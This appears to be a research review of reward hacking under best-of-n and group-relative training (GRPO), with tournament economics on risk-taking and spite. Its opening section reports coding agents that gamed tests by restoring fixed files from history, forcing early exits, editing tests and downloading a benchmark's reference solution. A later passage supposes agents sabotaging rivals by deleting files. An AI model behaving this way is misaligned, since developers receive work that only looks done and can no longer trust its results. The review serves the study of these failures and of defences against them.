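Because an attempt can pass tests by cheating, Bhandari and colleagues had a language-model judge examine all 2,300 passing attempts. The judge could read the full run, the tests and the reference solution. It labelled 17 attempts as reward hacking: 4 of 430 without selection (0.9%) and 13 of 1,870 with it (0.7%). Of those 13, nine came from selection among four candidates and four from selection among eight. In three cases, the agent recovered an already fixed file from the project's version history instead of fixing it. In three more, the agent made a program exit early, so a memory check never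 reached the code that crashed.

In one of the 17 cases, the selector itself chose the shortcut. The task was ambiguous, and at turn 21 the selector picked a command that tried to reach the benchmark's public code repository, on the grounds that the source code probably defined the expected answer. Over the following turns, it picked commands that downloaded the repository and read the reference solution. Bhandari and colleagues conclude that a selector that rates commands only by progress can favour such shortcuts when a task is ambiguous.

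### Why the two studies differ

Both studies select single steps, so the difference in their results does not come from one selecting steps and the other whole runs. They differ more in what they count. In the robot study, a failure is a movement that the scorer overrates. The 17 hacks fooled the benchmark's final tests, whose results the selector never saw. If a developer ranks finished runs by test results, an agent that edits the tests can rank first because it passes them. Bhandari and colleagues' selector chooses a command that edits the tests only if the command also looks like honest progress.

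The closest match to an overrated movement is a command that the selector wrongly judges to be good. In one failed run, for example, Kimi-K3 preferred a command that ran its script to five others that followed the required format but did not run theirs. It later approved a wrong submission because the agent's own check had passed. The judge saw only passing runs, so the 17 cases leave out mistakes like this and failed attempts to cheat. The share of runs that ended in a wrong submission gives a rough check, and it also shows little sign of harm. With eight candidates, it fell from 44.9% to 34.6% for Qwen3.6 and stayed near 20% for K2-Horizon.

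The scorers also differ in quality. Khattar and colleagues made theirs wrong on purpose, while Bhandari and colleagues tested only selectors that were more capable than the generators, with at most eight candidates. An output that appears once in 100 samples turns up in 8% of groups of eight but in 53% of groups of 75, so a rare output that the scorer overrates is far more likely to be selected in the robot study.

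Finally, 17 cases are too few to show a modest effect. If attempts are independent, the counts are compatible with a hack rate under selection between a quarter and three times the rate without it. The true uncertainty is wider, because several hacks came from the same few tasks. With eight candidates alone, the upper limit is about two and a half times. A selector that always preferred a one-command hack to honest work could make such hacks up to eight times as common. The data make an increase that large unlikely, but they don't exclude a doubling.

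Choosing at every turn could in principle make shortcuts more likely than choosing among finished runs would. Best-of-8 over whole runs makes any given run at most eight times as likely. If a shortcut takes three unusual commands in a row, selection at each turn can multiply its probability by up to 8 × 8 × 8, or 512. The download of the reference solution took several commands selected in this way. But a selector that checks every command also has several chances to stop a shortcut. The agents also needed 40% to 50% fewer turns, which gave them fewer chances to take one.

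The scorer and the number of candidates probably explain most of the difference. There is some evidence that cheating stays rare when a developer uses a strong selector to pick among eight commands, but that evidence does not apply to ranking 75 finished runs by a test suite that the agent can edit.

### Soft best-of-n

The simplest remedy is to stop giving the top score a certain win. *Soft best-of-n* draws n samples, scores them, and then picks one at random with probability

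P(keep sample i) = exp(λ·rᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(λ·rⱼ),

where rᵢ is the score of sample i. At λ = 0 every sample has an equal chance. As λ grows, the rule approaches ordinary best-of-n.

In the example of eight attempts at a date bug, plain best-of-n always keeps attempt F, which edited the tests and passed all 40. With one point per test passed and λ = 1, soft best-of-n keeps F 62% of the time and D, the real fix with 39 passes, 23% of the time. Most of the remaining 15% goes to the partial patches. Soft best-of-n therefore picks the hack less often, but it sometimes gives the developer a mediocre patch when a better one was available.

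Khattar and colleagues tried four levels of softness on the robot, each with 75 candidates. Their softness setting, β, plays the same role as λ but is scaled to the spread of the scores. The table gives the settings they highlight for each planted error.

| Error in the simulator | Plain best-of-75: safe completion, violations | Soft selection: safe completion, violations | Setting |
|---|---|---|---|
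| Arm too weak | 48.7%, 7.8% | 53.0%, 5.2% | β = 16 |
| Arm too strong | 47.8%, 9.5% | 52.2%, 7.2% | β = 8 |
| Noisy positions | 44.5%, 9.8% | 45.8%, 8.2% | β = 2 |

No single setting was best for both safe completion and violations under every scorer error, and a developer usually doesn't know which error her scorer makes. The gains are also uncertain. Each figure comes from 600 episodes, and if those are independent, the largest improvement in safe completion, 4.4 points, is only about one and a half standard errors. Very soft selection (β = 0.5) lost most of the benefit of selecting among samples.

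The same researchers refitted the weights on safety and progress so that the less reliable score would count for less. The group near human hands had got worse between 30 and 75 candidates, but with the new weights its safe completion rose from 80% to 86% instead. Elsewhere the results were mixed. With the arm modelled as too weak, safe completion fell from 54.2% to 48.8% and violations rose from 3.2% to 5.1%. With noisy positions, the fitting procedure gave safety a weight of zero, and the robot completed more tasks safely but broke more constraints.

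### Finding the right amount of selection

Soft best-of-n has two settings, n and λ. To reduce them to one, Khalaf and colleagues propose *Best-of-Poisson*, which draws a random number from a Poisson distribution with mean μ, adds one, and runs ordinary best-of-n with that many samples. It therefore uses an average of μ + 1 samples per prompt. Randomizing the number of samples lets the method approximate the theoretical policy that stays closest to the original model in KL divergence for a given average score. That policy weights each output by an exponential of its score, and sampling from it exactly would take too much computation. When scores are uniformly distributed, Best-of-Poisson's KL divergence is within 0.007 of that policy's.

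It is not a defence against hacking by itself. In the experiments of Khalaf and colleagues, true reward under Best-of-Poisson rises and falls much as it does under best-of-n. What protects the developer is the choice of μ, n or λ, and they offer an algorithm for that choice, *HedgeTune*. It works in three steps:

1. Score a set of answers with both the cheap proxy and a trusted but expensive measure, such as a much larger reward model.
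2. Convert each proxy score to its quantile u, and record the average true reward t(u) at that quantile.
3. Find the setting at which a little more selection would neither raise nor lower the expected true reward.

For soft best-of-n, the last condition has a simple form:

Cov(t(u), u) = 0,

with the covariance taken over the outputs that the rule currently keeps. As long as higher-scoring outputs among them are also truly better, the covariance is positive and sharper selection pays. When it reaches zero, the developer should stop. For plain best-of-n, HedgeTune sets the derivative of expected true reward with respect to n to zero:

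∫₀¹ t(u) · (1 + n·ln u) · uⁿ⁻¹ du = 0.

Khalaf and colleagues tested this on 60,000 answers to a single prompt, using a proxy that they made wrong only for the top 5% of scores. From about n = 50 onward, soft best-of-n with the tuned λ gave about 10% more true reward than plain best-of-n with the same number of samples. But the true reward from plain best-of-n can already be past its peak by then, so a developer could recover some of that gain by drawing fewer samples. With the trained reward models described earlier, tuned soft selection matched the peak of plain best-of-n and did not decline as n grew further.

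The main drawback is that the developer needs trusted scores once, for calibration. The method also depends on what the calibration set contains. If a hack occurs once in 10,000 samples, a set of 1,000 answers will contain no example of it nine times out of ten. Because true reward can change direction more than once as n grows, the point where the derivative is zero may be a low point or a minor peak.

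### Discounting scores that may be wrong

The pessimistic rule that Huang and colleagues propose in place of best-of-n gives each output a weight

w = max(0, (r − c)/β),

where r is its score, β controls the caution, and c is a cut-off. The method draws N samples and sets c so that their weights average 1. It then draws a second batch, goes through it in order, and accepts each output with probability w/M, where M is the largest possible weight. The developer receives the first output that it accepts, or an extra unselected sample if it accepts none.

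β limits the weight, which is the factor by which selection changes an output's probability. In best-of-n that limit is n, so drawing more samples always makes selection more extreme. With a fixed β, once N is large enough, further samples only make the procedure more accurate. Huang and colleagues prove that expected true reward then stays above a floor however large N becomes, though it may still drop towards that floor if it starts out higher.

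On GSM8K with the OASST scorer, accuracy declined for best-of-n as N grew, but not for this method. The method requires a second batch of samples and a tuned β. The ideal β depends on the scorer's error and on how well the model covers good answers, and the developer may not know either. At that setting, the method also needs on the order of 1/ε samples, where ε is the scorer's typical error, while best-of-n at its own best setting needs on the order of ε^(−2/3). For ε = 0.001, ignoring constants, that is 1,000 samples compared with 100.

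*From Curiosity to Caution*, by Yu, Wu and Block, criticises this method as too conservative because it holds back unusual answers whether or not the scorer is likely to be wrong about them. According to Yu and colleagues, the method struggles to beat best-of-n with a well-chosen n. Block is an author of both papers.

Their alternative, *caution*, subtracts a separate penalty from each answer's score. A small second network learns from the model's typical answers to predict the reward model's internal activations, the numbers the reward model computes on the way to a score. It predicts well for familiar kinds of answer and poorly for strange ones, so the size of its error serves as the penalty. The developer keeps the answer with the highest score after the deduction. The method requires training the small network and running two extra passes per answer, which can run in parallel with the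 scoring.

| Accuracy at the best n → at n = 512 | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model only | 79.3% → 71.5% | 11.5% → 8.5% | 17.3% → 1.7% |
| Reward model minus penalty | 82.6% → 81.1% | 12.3% → 10.1% | 18.5% → 11.0% |
| Penalty only | 81.3% → 80.3% | 13.6% → 11.9% | 22.9% → 22.1% |

On GSM8K, caution gains 9.6 percentage points at n = 512, and 3.3 points when each method uses its best n. The paper's figure of 15.5% is a relative gain that compares caution at its best n with the plain reward model at n = 512. The weight on caution's penalty does not need very precise tuning. When Yu and colleagues varied it, final accuracy on GSM8K was 76.0% at 0.4 and between 80% and 81% at 0.6 and 0.8.

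The last row of the table shows that the penalty alone did better on both of the other benchmarks than any combination with the reward model in the table, even though the second network had trained only on GSM8K. On BigBench-Hard, the reward model was so misleading that the developer would have done best to ignore it and choose the most ordinary answer. No softness setting can fix a scorer like that, because any preference for its higher scores is a mistake.

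It is less clear what the penalty detects. In the paper's example, it moved a wrong solution from first place to 996th, but that solution had also failed to give its answer in the required format, so some of the gain may come from penalizing badly formatted answers. The second network is trained on the model's own samples, with no labels for which are good, so a hack that the model produces often will resemble the training data and incur little penalty. Caution should work best against rare hacks, which are also the ones that reach the top rank when n is large.

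### Quantilizers

The oldest of these proposals, the *quantilizer*, needs no estimate of where the scorer goes wrong. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), described it in a 2016 workshop paper. A quantilizer ranks possible actions by expected utility and picks one at random from the top fraction q. With q = 1/4, it would pick either F or D, with equal probability, from the eight attempts at the date bug.

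MIRI's *New paper* (2015) gives the guarantee: the expected cost is at most 1/q times what it would be without selection. The reason is short. An output in the top fraction becomes 1/q times as likely as before, and every other output becomes impossible. If c(y) ≥ 0 is the harm that output y would do, then

E[c(y) after selection] ≤ (1/q) · E[c(y) before selection].

The developer doesn't need to know what the harmful outputs are or how the scorer ranks them. MIRI adds that no other rule with the same limit on harm achieves higher expected utility.

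Best-of-n gives a similar guarantee, with n in place of 1/q, so we can fairly compare rules that make an output at most 10 times as common. The table applies four such rules to the earlier made-up case, in which the top 1% of outputs by score are worthless hacks.

| Rule | Setting | Share of hacks | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | n = 10 | 9.6% | 0.81 |
| Soft best-of-n from a very large pool | λ = 10 | 9.5% | 0.81 |
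| Pessimism of Huang and colleagues | β = 0.02 | 9.8% | 0.84 |
| Quantilizer | q = 0.1 | 10% | 0.85 |

Softer selection gives little extra protection here when the limit is the same. All four rules deliver a hack about one time in ten, and the better ones gain only by choosing better honest outputs, which requires drawing more samples. The practical difference is that the softer rules' limits don't change as the number of samples grows. If the developer moves to 100 samples, best-of-n delivers a hack 63% of the time, while the quantilizer stays at 10% because it now picks at random among the top 10.

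A quantilizer can make a harmful action up to 1/q times as likely as it is without selection, so its safety depends on how often unselected samples cause harm. If one unselected sample in 1,000 would wipe a database, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 may do so once in 100. MIRI also notes that quantilizers do badly in repeated games and when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility. The weakness in repeated games matters for agents that select at every step. If an agent picks each command from the top tenth, a plan that needs three unusual commands in a row can become up to 1,000 times as likely, even though each command becomes at most 10 times as likely.

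## Why ranking rewards risk, above all for those who are behind

When only the best of several scores counts, a wider spread of scores can help more than a higher average. A contestant who is behind has an extra reason to gamble, because steady work probably won't be enough to catch up, while a leader usually does better by playing safe. Economists have modelled these incentives and checked the models against the behaviour of athletes, fund managers and laboratory volunteers. The predictions apply to language models only under conditions that plain best-of-n does not meet.

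### Keeping the best score makes spread valuable

In this made-up example, a developer can choose between two policies. The safe policy's scores follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The risky policy's scores have a mean of −0.5 and a standard deviation of 2, so they are worse on average and twice as variable.

| Samples drawn | Expected best score, safe policy | Expected best score, risky policy |
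|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.63 |
| 4 | 1.03 | 1.56 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 3.03 |

The safe policy is better with one sample, but the risky policy is better with as few as two, because the developer keeps only the higher score.

For n scores drawn from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the expected best score is μ + σ·eₙ, where eₙ is the expected highest of n draws from a standard normal distribution. Because eₙ grows with n, the standard deviation matters more relative to the mean as the developer draws more samples. At n = 16, eₙ is 1.77, so adding one point of standard deviation raises the expected best score as long as the mean falls by less than 1.77 points.

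Selection can favour risky samples even if no agent is trying to win. If 15 samples come from the safe distribution and one from the risky one, the risky sample ranks first 14% of the time, more than twice its equal share of 6%. Against a single safe sample, it would rank first only 41% of the time. Selection can therefore favour a risky sample in a large group even if it would not in a small one.

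Rewarding risk is often good for the developer. If she wants one fast algorithm and failed drafts use up only computing time, she should prefer a policy that takes chances. It is bad for her if the extra spread in scores comes from the scorer's errors, or if failed attempts do damage while they run, since discarding the output of an agent that wiped a live database doesn't restore the data.

### Why a gamble helps those who are behind

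Suppose that two agents learn each other's scores partway through a task. One of them leads by d points (d is negative if it is behind), and the remaining work will change the gap by a normally distributed amount with mean 0 and standard deviation s. Its chance of finishing ahead is

Φ(d/s),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z.

| Position | Chance of winning at s = 1 | at s = 2 |
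|---|---|---|
| One point ahead | 84% | 69% |
| Level | 50% | 50% |
| One point behind | 16% | 31% |
| Three points behind | 0.1% | 7% |
| Five points behind | almost 0 | 0.6% |

More noise moves both agents' chances towards 50%, which helps the one behind and hurts the one ahead. The agent one point behind would gain from a gamble that doubled s, even if the gamble lowered its expected score, as long as the loss was less than a point. With a loss of half a point, for example, its chance of winning would still rise from 16% to 23%.

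The same arithmetic applies to reward hacks. Suppose a hack always wins unless the developer detects it and disqualifies the agent. With s = 1, an agent that is one point ahead gains from the hack only if the chance of detection is below 16%, while an agent that is one point behind gains if the chance is below 84%. If the developer cannot detect the hack, both agents gain, but the one behind gains far more.

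Extra risk helps contestants who are moderately behind more than those who are far behind. Doubling s adds 15 percentage points to the chance of winning at one point behind, about 16 at 1.4 points, 7 at three points and less than 1 at five. An agent that cared only about winning should gamble at any of these distances. But if a gamble has some other downside, such as extra work or a penalty for finishing last, a contestant with almost no chance of winning has little reason to take the gamble. Risk-taking might then rise as the deficit grows and fall once the deficit is large.

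### What happens when contestants choose their own risk

The economic theory of such contests builds on Lazear and Rosen (1981), in *Rank-Order Tournaments as Optimum Labor Contracts*. In their model, two workers compete for a fixed prize. Each worker's output is μ + ε, where μ is the skill in which the worker has invested, at a cost C(μ), and ε is luck. The worker with the higher output receives W₁ and the other W₂, whatever the margin between them. In equilibrium, each invests until

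C′(μ) = (W₁ − W₂) · g(0).

Here C′(μ) is the cost of a little more skill, and g(0) is the probability density of a tie in luck, which measures how likely the contest is to be close enough for a little extra skill to decide it. Effort therefore rises with the gap between the prizes and falls as luck plays a bigger role. If luck is normally distributed, doubling its standard deviation halves g(0). Lazear and Rosen show that, with suitable prizes, risk-neutral workers choose effort as efficiently as they would if paid by output. But they note that workers in their model cannot choose the variance.

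Hvide (2002), in *Tournament Rewards and Risk Taking*, adds that choice and finds that the only equilibrium has excessive risk and little effort. Brookins, Brown and Ryvkin (2024), reviewing this literature in *Evidence Gathering under Competitive and Noncompetitive Rewards*, describe the prediction as maximal risk and zero effort, however large the gap between the prizes. The formula Φ(d/s) suggests why. As s grows, the chance of winning approaches 50% whatever the lead, so a contestant who gambles heavily without working can win almost half the time, and a diligent rival gains little from the extra effort. Hvide's remedy is to give the top prize to the contestant with the "most moderate" output, which can make low risk and high effort an equilibrium.

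A developer or employer can also spread the prizes over more ranks. Nutz and Zhang (2021), in *Reward Design in Risk-Taking Contests*, study players who each watch a private score move up and down at random and decide when to stop. A player whose score reaches zero is out. Nutz and Zhang prove that more unequal prizes lead to a riskier equilibrium. The table shows the results of their formulas for 16 players whose scores start at 1 and have no tendency to drift up or down.

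| Who receives a prize | Highest final score | Median final score |
|---|---|---|
| Only the first | 16 | 0.0005 |
| The top eight, equally | 2 | 1 |
| Everyone except the last, equally | 1.07 | 1.07 |

The average final score is 1 in every row because each gamble is fair. When only first place earns a reward, the winner finishes with 8.3 on average, and at least half the players end up with almost nothing.

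The best prize rule depends on whose result matters. Nutz and Zhang show that a winner-take-all prize is always best for raising the top player's score. With ten players and no drift in scores, the best rule for raising the fifth-place score pays equal prizes to the top seven. If scores tend to drift downwards, gambling for longer lowers the average score, and more equal prizes reduce that loss. A developer faces a similar conflict if she rewards a model for its best of k attempts but later relies on single attempts.

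Risk-taking also makes the ranking less informative. In *Less competition, more meritocracy?*, Fang and Noe (2018) model a contest between strong and weak contestants, who may choose any gamble whose average equals their ability. With more rivals, they choose riskier gambles, so a high rank is weaker evidence of ability. Past a certain pool size, adding contestants no longer raises the expected ability of the winners, whereas it always does in earlier work they cite, where contestants cannot control their luck. Samples in plain best-of-n do not change with the size of their group, so this reason for poor selection does not apply to them.

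For a large pool, Fang and Noe propose approving more candidates than there are places and then choosing among them by lottery, which gives contestants less reason to take risks. A quantilizer selects in the same way, but its limit on harm holds even if the samples are generated without information about the selection rule.

*Lowering the bar and limiting the field* (2018), an earlier version of the paper, states that long odds and large prizes increase the incentive to take risks, "particularly for weaker competitors". Some of its examples are closer to reward hacking than to honest risk-taking, such as local officials who misreport economic output to win promotion and researchers who falsify data to win grants. It cites these cases from other work and does not test whether weaker competitors cheat more.

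### When the leader gambles instead

This leaves open how a leader reacts to a rival's gamble. *Strategic Mutual Fund Tournaments* (2024) criticises much of the research on investment funds for ignoring that reaction. Funds with the best annual returns attract a disproportionate share of new money, so managers compete for rank. An influential 1996 paper by Brown, Harlow and Starks argued that managers who trail at mid-year should take more risk, and found that they did. Later researchers often assumed that leaders would not respond.

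The model in *Risk-taking behavior in mutual fund tournaments* (Taylor, 2003) predicts the opposite, that leading managers take more risk after an interim review and trailing managers take less. The prediction reverses because each manager is trying to beat a rival who can respond. If the target were fixed, the trailing manager could gamble and hope to reach it.

In a made-up example, one manager leads another by a point. Each can hold cash or buy the same stock, which will add a random amount with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 2 to the buyer's score. If both make the same choice, the gap stays the same and the leader wins, so the trailing manager can win only by choosing differently. The trailing manager wins 40% of the time by buying while the leader holds cash, and 23% of the time by holding cash while the leader buys.

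The leader therefore wants to match the trailing manager's choice, and the trailing manager wants to avoid a match, so neither should be predictable. In equilibrium, the leader buys the stock 64% of the time and the trailing manager only 36%. The trailing manager is more likely to win by being the only one who buys than by being the only one who doesn't, so the leader usually buys too. If the stock's mean were −0.5 instead, the percentages would swap and the trailing manager would again take more risk than the leader.

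The leader can block a gamble only if both would win or lose the same bet. Nieken and Sliwka (2010), in *Risk-taking tournaments*, analyse two contestants who choose at the same time between a safe and a risky strategy. The correlation between the two risky outcomes proves crucial, as does the size of the lead. If each gamble has a standard deviation of s and their correlation is ρ, the gap changes with a standard deviation of

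s · √(2(1 − ρ))

when both gamble, compared with s when only one does. A leader who expects the rival to gamble can therefore make the result more certain by joining in if ρ is above 1/2. With a one-point lead, s = 2 and no difference in average, a leader who plays safe wins 69% of the time. Joining in raises that to 87% if ρ is 0.9 and lowers it to 64% if the gambles are independent. Nieken and Sliwka also ran the contest in a laboratory, where the participants mostly behaved as the model predicted.

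Coding agents that consider the same exploit could face highly correlated gambles. Whether editing the tests earns a perfect score may depend on one fact about the developer's set-up, which is the same for every agent. In theory, a leading agent that saw a rival edit its tests should do the same to protect its lead. An agent that saw only its own run would have to guess what the others were doing.

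### How people behave when they are behind

Weightlifting offers unusually clear evidence because athletes announce each weight before they attempt it, so researchers can observe the risk an athlete chose separately from the result. Genakos and Pagliero (2012), in *Interim Rank, Risk Taking, and Performance in Dynamic Tournaments*, used 41,550 observations of 3,763 athletes at the Olympic Games and the World and European Championships from 1990 to 2006. Each athlete has three attempts at each of two lifts, and only the heaviest successful attempt at each lift counts. Announcing a heavier weight is riskier because it increases the difference between the results of success and failure.

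Athletes in sixth place announced 1.8 kg more than athletes in first place, about half the usual increase from one attempt to the next. Below sixth place, the announced weights fell again, and after 17th place they did not differ significantly from the leader's. This fits the calculation above, in which extra risk does little for a contestant far behind. The effect was strongest among athletes just behind the leaders, so it is too simple to say that those behind take more risks.

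An athlete can fall behind because of a bad day, which might also affect the weight they announce next. Genakos and Pagliero partly address this by comparing attempts by the same athlete within one competition. But ranks were not randomly assigned, so their evidence for an effect of rank is weaker than experimental evidence. They also found that athletes were at least 10% more likely to succeed at a given weight when in sixth place than when in first, perhaps because leaders performed worse under pressure. Comparing results alone would mix this effect on performance with the effect of rank on how much risk athletes choose to take.

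*Reference Points, Risk-Taking Behavior, and Competitive Outcomes in Sequential Settings* (Nishihata and Otani, 2024) found that bench-press competitors attempted heavier weights under pressure from a rival ranked above them, but also under pressure from one ranked below. Lifters trying to overtake someone succeeded less often, while those defending their position succeeded slightly more often. The competitions were amateur events with no direct prize money, so the lifters reacted to rank without a direct financial reward.

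The evidence from investment funds is mixed. *Termination Risk, Multiple Managers and Mutual Fund Tournaments* examined funds from 1992 to 1999 and found that those close behind the top performers had stronger incentives to take risks than those at the top, which tended to protect their position. The danger of being fired seemed to restrain managers of poorly performing funds. This gives the weakest contestants another reason to be cautious, and a developer would create a similar incentive by penalising very low scores.

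*Leading Effect, Risk Taking and Sabotage in Two-Stage Tournaments* found no support for the standard predictions in a natural experiment with professional teams. The teams had clear incentives and started from unequal positions, but the trailing teams did not show the expected increase in risk in the final stage. Laboratory results are also less extreme than the theory predicts. Brookins and colleagues report that participants in one earlier test of tournament theory reduced their effort when there was more noise, as predicted, but did not choose the highest available risk.

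Brookins and colleagues ran their own experiment on a different form of risk, which is deciding without checking enough evidence. A coding agent would take this risk by submitting a patch without running the tests. Participants guessed whether most of 15 hidden cards were red or green. Turning over cards before a guess made the guess more accurate but left fewer resources for later ones. When participants knew nothing about their peers, competitive pay could lead them to check more cards than non-competitive pay did. When they saw both their peers' strategies and scores, competitive pay led them to check fewer. The effect of competition on risk-taking therefore depended on what participants knew about each other.

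These studies suggest that people who are behind but still within reach of a prize often take more risks, though not in every setting. Leaders sometimes take more risks too.

### Spite is a different incentive

Ranking can also reward contestants for lowering their rivals' scores. In the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI Competitions Without Spiteful Incentives*, the computer scientist Caspar Oesterheld calls this *spite* and distinguishes it from the incentive to take risks. A gamble changes s, the uncertainty about how the gap between two agents will move, while spite changes d by lowering a rival's score.

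Oesterheld's example uses the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate. Suppose a player occasionally gets a chance to lower the opponent's score by 100 points, without losing any of its own and without the opponent noticing. A player rewarded for points has no reason to do this, but a player rewarded for rank always does, and would even give up a few points for the chance.

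Spite is strongest with only two contestants, because one's loss is the other's gain. In a large field, a random opponent is unlikely to be the rival who matters, so harming that opponent brings little benefit, unless only two contestants have a realistic chance of winning and can recognise each other. Risk-taking, by contrast, tends to increase with the number of rivals, as in Fang and Noe's model. A developer who moves from two competing agents to 20 might therefore see less sabotage and more risk-taking.

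Harming opponents and gambling also have different remedies. To prevent harm, Oesterheld proposes splitting the contestants into two groups. Each contestant plays only against the other group, and the organiser ranks it only within its own, so nobody can gain rank by harming an opponent. The scores are less reliable, though, because each contestant faces about half as many opponents. Contestants also still have a reason to gamble, because the split keeps the prize for first place.

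Coding agents that work in isolated copies of the code can't harm each other, but each can still gamble by throwing out its own working code and starting again. If agents share a server, one might also sabotage a rival by deleting its files or using up the available memory. Anyone studying the logs should count sabotage separately from gambles, because isolation would prevent only the sabotage.

### When the theory applies to model samples

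In Lazear and Rosen's model, workers know the prizes and the rules before they invest, and in Fang and Noe's, contestants also know how many rivals and places there are. In plain best-of-n, the prompt may not mention the other runs or how the developer will choose among them, so the model has no information about a contest to respond to. Training can substitute for this information, since the policy may learn to take the risks that win even if the prompt never mentions a contest.

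The agent must also act as if rank mattered. People often do so even when they aren't paid for rank. Brookins and colleagues describe an investment experiment in which learning their relative positions changed the kinds of risk that leaders and followers chose, whether or not their pay depended on rank. A language model might have picked up the same tendency from human writing, or it might ignore its rank and continue with the task, and only experiments that tell models their rank can settle which.

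An agent that wants only to give the developer the best possible result also has reason to take risks under best-of-n if it knows that she will discard the worse attempts, so risk-taking is not necessarily a sign of rivalry. With the two policies from the start of this section, the expected best score is 0.56 for two safe samples, 0.63 for two risky ones and 0.66 for one of each. Two cooperative agents should therefore use one approach each, even though the risky one would lose a direct contest more than half the time.

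Finally, ranking can encourage risk only if the agent has safer and riskier options to choose between. A bug with one obvious fix may not offer that choice. The type of score matters too. With a single pass-or-fail result, the chance that at least one of n independent samples passes depends only on n and each sample's chance of passing, so the agent gains nothing by accepting a lower chance of passing in exchange for more varied results. If the score counts tests passed or measures running time, the agent can gain by accepting a worse average score in exchange for more variation.

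These conditions are enough for a contest to encourage risk in general. But an agent can gamble because it is behind only if it also has interim feedback, or at least an estimate of its position.

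## Training on scores relative to the group

The way a method turns a group's scores into updates affects how strongly it teaches a model to hack or gamble. GRPO in its simplest form only subtracts the group's mean score, and it favours the same outputs as training on raw scores would. The standard form also divides by the spread of the scores, and some newer methods replace scores with ranks. Both changes make updates depend more on how often an output beats the others and less on the margin, so training can reinforce a gamble that lowers the average score.

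### The GRPO update

For each prompt, the developer draws a group of K samples from the current policy and scores them. Sample i has the advantage

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − r̄) / s,

where rᵢ is its score, and r̄ and s are the mean and standard deviation of the K scores. *Multi-Reward Hacking* (2026) sets this beside a variant called Dr. GRPO, which leaves out the division:

Aᵢ = rᵢ − r̄.

Training then moves the model's parameters in the direction

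Σᵢ Aᵢ · ∇ log π(yᵢ | x).

The term ∇ log π(yᵢ | x) is the change in parameters that most increases the log-probability of sample yᵢ, so the update makes a sample more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. In the version that *Spend Your Rollouts Where It Counts* (Kim, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes, every word or word fragment in a sample gets the same advantage. If an agent works honestly for an hour and then edits the tests, the update reinforces the honest work as much as the edit.

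Two further terms limit the change. Clipping removes the incentive to move a sample's probability beyond a set proportion in one round of updates. A penalty discourages the policy from drifting from a reference model, but developers can weaken or omit it, and Kim and colleagues set it to zero. Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, calculate that with a penalty weight of 0.04, the default in a popular training library, the trained policy may mostly reflect the reward and barely reflect the reference model.

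### One hack among eight samples

Suppose that seven honest samples score 0.5 and one hack scores 1.0. The mean is 0.5625 and the standard deviation is 0.165, so the hack's advantage is 2.65 and each honest sample's is −0.38. If the hack scored only 0.51, both numbers would stay the same. Vojnovic and Yun point out that the division makes advantages independent of the scale of the scores. A single high score among K − 1 equal ones always gets √(K − 1), and the others get −1/√(K − 1). (Some programs calculate the standard deviation with K − 1 in place of K, which gives 2.47 and −0.35 here.)

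Dr. GRPO omits the division by the standard deviation, so the hack's advantage falls from 0.44 to 0.009 when its score falls from 1.0 to 0.51. A developer can therefore weaken a hack's reinforcement under Dr. GRPO by lowering its score. Under standard GRPO, lowering the score has no effect in this group as long as it stays above the honest score. In practice, honest scores vary, and a hack scoring 0.51 would hardly stand out if they ranged from 0.4 to 0.6.

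The advantages also change as the hack spreads. The table assumes again that honest samples score 0.5 and hacks score 1.0.

| Hacks among the eight samples | With division: hack, honest | Without division: hack, honest |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.65, −0.38 | 0.44, −0.06 |
| 2 | 1.73, −0.58 | 0.38, −0.13 |
| 4 | 1.00, −1.00 | 0.25, −0.25 |
| 7 | 0.38, −2.65 | 0.06, −0.44 |
| 8 | 0, none left | 0, none left |

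Kim and colleagues show that the positive advantages in a group sum to at most K/2. Here the sum reaches that maximum when four samples, half the group, hack, so updates for this prompt are strongest then.

When all eight samples hack, every advantage is zero, so the group contributes nothing to the update and the policy does not unlearn the hack. If a later group contains one honest sample, that sample gets an advantage of −2.65, which pushes the policy back towards hacking. Only the drift penalty, if there is one, or what the model learns on other prompts can counteract this.

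Methods that save computing time could hide reward hacking. Kim and colleagues propose drawing a few pilot samples for each prompt and spending the rest of the budget on prompts with mixed results. Their method removes a prompt from later rounds once every pilot sample succeeds. If every pilot sample exploited a flaw in the scorer, the prompt would look solved and the developer would stop sampling it.

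### What happens to low-ranked honest samples

In the example, seven samples lose probability although nothing is wrong with them. *STAR-GRPO* (2026) identifies this as a structural weakness of group-relative training, because an undeserved reward shifts the baseline and so changes the other samples' advantages.

A single hack can make training discourage even the best honest sample. Suppose one honest sample scores 0.55 and the other seven score 0.5. The better sample has an advantage of 2.65. If a hack that scores 1.0 replaces one of the seven, the mean rises to 0.57 and the best honest sample's advantage drops to −0.11. The update then makes that sample slightly less likely, although its score hasn't changed.

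Training on scores relative to the group doesn't teach a model to take risks when its rank is low, because a low score only makes whatever the sample did less likely. But later samples become riskier if reward hacks or lucky gambles get the highest scores.

Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, analyse which outputs gain probability in a simplified model of this kind of training. Outputs that score below the policy's initial average generally do not gain probability unless they resemble high-scoring outputs, because an update that favours one output also favours others with similar features. A low-scoring honest answer could gain in this way, and so could a hack that has not yet appeared in any sample, if it resembles one that the scorer has rewarded.

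They also prove that a wrong score on a very unlikely output has a negligible effect. This offers some reassurance about rare hacks, but the proof requires the output's starting probability to be below a limit that shrinks exponentially with the length of training. The proof also covers only plain expected reward, and dividing by the standard deviation can greatly increase the weight of a lone high scorer. If a hack appears in 1% of samples, about one in 13 groups of eight contains at least one example, and a lone example gets the full weight of 2.65.

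Lower scores for honest work are sometimes useful. Shang and colleagues find that a common, mediocre output can gain probability and delay progress for an arbitrarily long time, so a scorer that underrates it can speed up learning. But this helps only if a better honest output replaces the mediocre one, and in the example the replacement is a hack.

### Why GRPO is not in itself a tournament

Within a group, each of the eight samples gets a higher advantage when the others score lower. This competition disappears from the expected update if each reward depends only on its own sample and the developer doesn't divide by the standard deviation.

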